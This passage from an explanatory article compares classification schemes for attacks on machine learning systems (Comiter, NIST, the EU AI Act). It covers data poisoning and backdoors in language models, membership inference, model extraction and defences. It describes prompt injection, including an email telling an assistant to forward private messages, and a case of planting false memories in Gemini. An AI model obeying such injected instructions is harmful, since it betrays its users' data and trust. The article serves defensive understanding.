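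The formula's results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers chose its constants. The formula also implies that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect, yet 50,000 of them without clean data did in a different model. The effect isn't limited to language models. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, a corner patch made the network misread 9.8% of digits of kinds that the researchers had never poisoned, and 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves, and they adapted existing language models instead of training new ones, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in commercial training.

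### Real incidents

Vassilev and colleagues describe three documented cases. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails intended to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In the third case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the malware-checking service VirusTotal to misclassify the family.

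In all of these cases, the attackers influenced what a system collected. They didn't have to break into anything, because the operators kept updating their models on whatever the public sent. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training, but anyone who could send a message to these services had a little of that control. Three cases are also a small sample, and probably a skewed one, since people noticed Tay because it failed in public, whereas a good backdoor may never be discovered.

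### What defenders can catch

Data validation works best against crude poison. In the face-recognition example, software that looks for outliers would flag the four images near 8 because the other six are near 2. An early method for spam filters tests each training example and discards it if adding it makes the filter less accurate. A backdoor can pass that test because it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Checking labels doesn't catch "clean-label" attacks either, because their labels are correct. In these attacks, the attacker submits a specially crafted file and lets an outside antivirus tool label it.

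In the German experiment, a reviewer could read all 5,000 lists, or train a model on them alone, and reasonably conclude that they were harmless. Developers therefore need to test the model trained on the full mixture, and even then they have to guess the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing sources, though they haven't tested this.

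A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If a developer records the hash of a finished model or stored dataset and keeps it where an intruder can't reach it, a later comparison will reveal whether the file has been altered or replaced. But a matching hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so a model poisoned during training will still pass the check. Hashes are also awkward for a system like Gmail's filter, where the legitimate model keeps changing.

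Inspecting the model is the only one of these checks that a customer with a downloaded file can always attempt. Some tools search for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign images to one class, which would suggest a planted trigger. Others train a second model to recognise poisoned models, which can require training thousands of example models first. Most of these tools rely on the trigger being fixed, so they may miss a backdoor that responds to a kind of car or a style of writing. Vassilev and colleagues also cite Khaddaj and colleagues' result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

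Some defences limit the damage without identifying the poisoned data. A developer can split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take the majority vote of their predictions. If an attacker plants four images and each goes into only one of eleven parts, at most four models are corrupted, and the other seven still form a majority whenever they agree with one another. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. In federated learning, the server can cap how much any one participant changes the shared model, but this usually lowers accuracy and stops only some attacks.

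A developer who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by pruning the network or training it further on clean data. Retraining from scratch is safer only if the developer finds the poisoned examples, because otherwise the new model will learn the same backdoor. Researchers have built tools that trace a known failure to the training examples that caused it, but a developer can use them only after the backdoor has caused a failure and with a copy of the original training data.

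## Translating the label into NIST's taxonomy, and the attacks that fit neither class

Researchers had separated attacks on training from attacks on a trained model long before Comiter did. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) called them causative and exploratory attacks. A causative attack influences the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't influence training but probes the system, or analyses it offline, to find out what will get past it. These categories match poisoning and input attacks only roughly, because "exploratory" also covers probing that never leads to an altered input.

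Barreno and colleagues also classified attacks by how narrow the target is and what kind of harm the attacker wants. In their example of an intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic for break-ins, an integrity attack makes the system accept an intrusion as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. Comiter's alarm that reacts to stray cats until somebody switches it off is an availability attack in this sense. He discusses such aims but doesn't classify attacks by them.

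Two attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes show why the aim is worth recording. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a "dictionary attack", in which the attacker sends emails containing a huge list of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it starts blocking legitimate mail. In a "focused attack", the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a customer's order to a competitor, by sending emails built around words likely to appear in it. Both are dataset poisoning in Comiter's scheme, but a victim would soon notice the mail lost to a dictionary attack and might never notice the single message lost to a focused one.

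The older scheme also allowed for systems that never stop learning. Huang and colleagues attacked a detector that learned what normal network traffic looked like and retrained every week. They added junk traffic and increased it by a fixed percentage each week, so that the detector gradually came to accept it. Increasing the junk by 5% a week let many more attacks through within a few weeks, while increasing it by 1% took much longer but was harder to notice. Training and deployment overlap in a system like this, so knowing whether an attack happened before or after deployment doesn't help classify it.

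### NIST's five dimensions

NIST published the first edition of its taxonomy in January 2024. The edition that Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025 was still the latest in early December 2026, although NIST had planned to update it every year. Newer NIST projects on AI security don't replace the taxonomy.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive, like a sign classifier, or generative, like a chatbot. The stage is either training or deployment, and this distinction is the closest equivalent to Comiter's division between poisoning and input attacks.

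An attacker can have one of four goals. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model, or private data that a generative system can access. Misuse, which applies only to generative systems, means getting around the owner's limits, for example to make a chatbot give instructions that those limits normally block.

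Capabilities are what the attacker can control. For predictive systems, these include the training data and its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs. Some attackers can only send queries. For generative systems, NIST adds "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read.

NIST classifies attackers by knowledge, from white-box through gray-box to black-box, and Comiter's four levels of access don't match these categories exactly. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, so someone who has only the model file or only the dataset is strictly a gray-box attacker. Attackers who can only send queries are black-box attackers, whether the system returns detailed scores or just a final decision. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

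The 2025 edition also gives each kind of attack an identifier. Vassilev (2025), in the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, says the identifiers are meant to allow precise references and help companies build compliance-checking products. The first two digits indicate a category: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for the supply chain. These digits aren't a reliable guide to the attacker's goal, because prompt injection is numbered NISTAML.018, in the availability category, but NIST lists it under all four goals. An incident record should therefore include the goal as well as the number.

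### The same cases in both schemes

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model take as much time or use as much power as possible.

| Case | Comiter's class | NIST's class | Identifier | Goal in NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taped stop sign | Input | Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |
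| Poisoned dataset | Poisoning (dataset) | Data, targeted or backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.013, .024 or .023 | Availability for .013, integrity for the others |
| Backdoor planted through federated learning | Poisoning (algorithm) | Model poisoning | NISTAML.026 | Integrity |
| Swapped model file | Poisoning (model) | Closest to supply-chain model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | Depends on the new file |
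| Model copied through queries | Neither | Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Privacy |
| Membership inference | Neither | Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Privacy |
| Input that exhausts computing power | Input, if delay counts as a malfunction | Energy-latency attack | NISTAML.014 | Availability |
| Instruction hidden in a web page | Input | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Availability, integrity or privacy |

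On its publication page, NIST warns of an error on page x, which contains the whole index for predictive systems and the start of the index for generative systems. The identifiers in the table match those in the body of the document.

"Poisoned dataset" has three possible translations because NIST classifies these attacks by their effect on the model. An attack that makes the model worse at everything is data poisoning. One that changes the answer for a few chosen cases, such as making a face-recognition system mistake Bob for Alice, is targeted poisoning. One that adds a trigger the attacker can use later is backdoor poisoning, and backdoor attacks that leave the labels correct have a separate number, NISTAML.021.

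The detail in NIST's taxonomy helps a security team choose what to test, since ordinary accuracy checks can easily miss a backdoor. A manager who just has to decide whether to protect the training data needs only Comiter's label, "poisoning", and can learn his whole scheme in a few minutes. NIST's taxonomy takes much longer to learn, and someone who doesn't yet know the attacker's goal can't fill in every column.

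### What "model poisoning" means

"Model poisoning" is the term most likely to be mistranslated. Comiter uses it for tampering with the finished model file, and calls attacks on federated learning "algorithm poisoning". NIST calls those federated learning attacks model poisoning, because a participant who sends a corrupted update changes the model directly.

Comiter doesn't use the term "model poisoning attacks" consistently either. His section on algorithm poisoning in the Belfer Center report says federated learning is vulnerable to them, which matches NIST's usage, but earlier he uses the term for poisoning in general. It's safer to ignore the name and classify an attack by what the attacker changed.

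The best match for a swapped model file is NIST's supply-chain entry, which covers models that a supplier or distributor has tampered with. The match is imperfect because an intruder could replace the file on a company's own server without any supplier being involved, and NIST leaves attacks on the platform itself to conventional cybersecurity. The altered file would still fit NIST's general description of model poisoning, which is directly modifying a trained model to add malicious functions.

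The phrase "algorithm poisoning" could also mislead someone whose training code has been changed. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the random choices a program makes during training, so that the finished model does badly on selected classes. In plain English, that is poisoning the algorithm, but NIST classifies it as a supply chain attack, under NISTAML.051.

Vassilev points out that several common model file formats can run hidden code when someone opens the file. An attacker could swap in such a file to install ordinary malware without changing the model's predictions. This would fall outside Comiter's definition of an AI attack because the AI system still works, although checking the file's hash would help against it too.

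### Attacks in which nothing malfunctions

Comiter defines an AI attack as one meant to make a system malfunction, which excludes attacks that only extract information. Barreno and colleagues' scheme had a similar gap, which Huang and colleagues acknowledged when they added privacy as a third kind of violation.

Membership inference is the clearest case of an attack that fits neither class. Training reduces a model's loss on the examples it sees, so the loss on those examples tends to be unusually low. In one simple attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below the average training loss. Suppose that average is 0.2, and a hospital's model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 95%. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.05, so the attacker guesses that the patient was in the training data. At a probability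 of 60%, the loss would be about 0.51, and the attacker would guess that the patient was not. If everyone in the training data had a rare disease, correctly guessing that a patient was included reveals that the patient had it.

This method makes mistakes because a model can have a low loss on an easy case it has never seen. More elaborate attacks correct for this by training many comparison models. The hospital's model gives correct answers throughout. NIST cites theoretical work by Feldman showing that a model may have to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible, so the leak can be a side effect of good performance.

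Copying a model through queries doesn't make it malfunction either. The simplest case is a linear model that adds a constant to its weighted sum of features. If an online service returns the exact total, an attacker can learn the constant by submitting all zeros. If the attacker then sets one feature to 1 and the rest to 0, the service returns the constant plus that feature's weight. An attacker can copy a whole model with 10,000 features this way in 10,001 queries.

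Neural networks are much harder to copy. According to NIST, exact extraction is impossible, and even building a model that always behaves the same way is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers can still make useful approximations or recover parts of a model. For example, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial language models using only queries.

Comiter discusses stolen and copied models only as help for someone preparing an input attack. Vassilev and colleagues partly agree, saying extraction is often a step towards other attacks. Comiter's scheme still has no label for a competitor who copies a model to avoid the cost of developing one and has no interest in fooling the original.

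The missing category also matters for defence, because neither checking a dataset for poison nor training on adversarial examples can replace differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a model's outputs can reveal about any one training record, which protects against membership inference. It doesn't protect against model extraction, because it was designed to hide the training data rather than the model.

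Some attacks combine poisoning with a breach of privacy. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive characteristic. Researchers have found that adding suitable examples to the training data beforehand can make this easier. Comiter's scheme covers the attacker's method, which is to change the training data, but not the aim of learning private information.

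### Inputs that waste time

An energy-latency attack is harder to classify. Comiter says that input attacks alter a system's output, but here the output may be correct but late. Whether the delay is a malfunction depends on the system's job. A slow photo-tagging service is mostly an expense, but a car that recognises a stop sign after passing it has failed. It seems reasonable to call the car's case an input attack and to record the goal as availability, which the term "input attack" alone doesn't indicate.

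Generative systems are open to a version of this attack that needs no technical skill. An attacker can put an instruction on a web page telling any model that reads it to carry out a long, pointless task before answering. The instruction can be very short, so limiting input length wouldn't stop it.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has looked up as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the instructions from the material they apply to. Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the person using the system types the attack. In the indirect form, someone else puts it where the model will read it, and the user is often the victim. For example, an email might contain an instruction for an assistant to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

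Prompt injection is an input attack if we classify attacks by where the attacker's change ended up, since the model file is intact. But while tape on a stop sign makes a classifier misread the sign, a language model may interpret injected text correctly and err by following the instructions in it. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands typed into an ordinary form.

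Comiter's explanation of input attacks, that learned patterns are brittle, therefore covers only part of the problem. Some injections use strange strings of characters found by an optimiser, much like adversarial examples, but plain sentences can also work. His perceivability axis doesn't transfer well either. An attacker can hide a long instruction in a part of a page that people never see, so the change is large but still invisible. An attacker can also make an injection spread by instructing an email assistant to send copies to everyone in the user's contacts.

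The two kinds of input attack also need different protections. Training can make a language model better at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources, but NIST advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed. Designers can give the model that reads web pages fewer permissions than the one that sends emails, so that a successful injection does less damage. A defender who knew only that an incident was an "input attack" wouldn't know to limit permissions this way.

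Jailbreaks, which NIST counts as misuse, are harder to classify when the model is public, because anyone can download the model and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The location test points to poisoning, since the model file has changed. But "misuse" describes this better, because the person who changed the file is the one using it and everyone else's copies are unchanged.

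### Text planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could write to these notes in Google's Gemini. He hid instructions in a document and asked Gemini to summarise it. The instructions told Gemini to save false information about the user the next time the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". Gemini then stored, among other things, that the user was 102 years old. Rehberger tested this on his own account, but a real attacker could plant something more useful, such as a preference for a particular company's products.

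The attack starts as an indirect prompt injection and then resembles poisoning, because deleting the document no longer helps. But the model file hasn't changed. The system adds the saved note to each new input, so the effect ends when somebody deletes the note, and retraining the model would not help. "Persistent input attack" would be a fair label in Comiter's scheme, unless the developer later trained a model on the saved notes, in which case the same text could become poison in the ordinary sense.

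NIST has no separate identifier for planted memories. Vassilev and colleagues mention memory only as a feature that agents (systems that let a model take actions with tools) may have. Their nearest entry is knowledge-base poisoning, in which an attacker adds text to a database that a language model searches before it answers. One method needs only a single poisoned document. Despite the name, they classify knowledge-base poisoning as indirect prompt injection rather than poisoning, which supports treating planted memories as inputs.

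### The AI Act's categories

The European Union's AI Act has its own list of threats. Article 15(5), which covers only high-risk systems, requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or "model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

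The Act's list includes both of Comiter's classes and adds confidentiality, so it covers model extraction and membership inference. It also gives "model poisoning" another meaning, the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". This exactly describes what happens when a company downloads a tampered model and adapts it. It doesn't fit well when someone swaps a file after training or corrupts a federated update, which isn't a pre-trained component. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* repeats the Act's wording, so this meaning will probably spread among people who work on compliance.

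The list doesn't name energy-latency attacks or prompt injection, but the paragraph's opening sentence is broader. It requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". That should cover a stranger who slows a system down or hides instructions in a web page. It's less clear whether it covers a jailbreak by a paying customer, who is authorised to use the system but not in that way.

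The Act also depends less on proving there was an attacker. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults as well as attacks. If a car misses a stop sign and nobody can tell whether the marks on the sign were sabotage or ordinary graffiti, Comiter's scheme can't classify the incident, but a regulator could still ask whether the system was robust enough.
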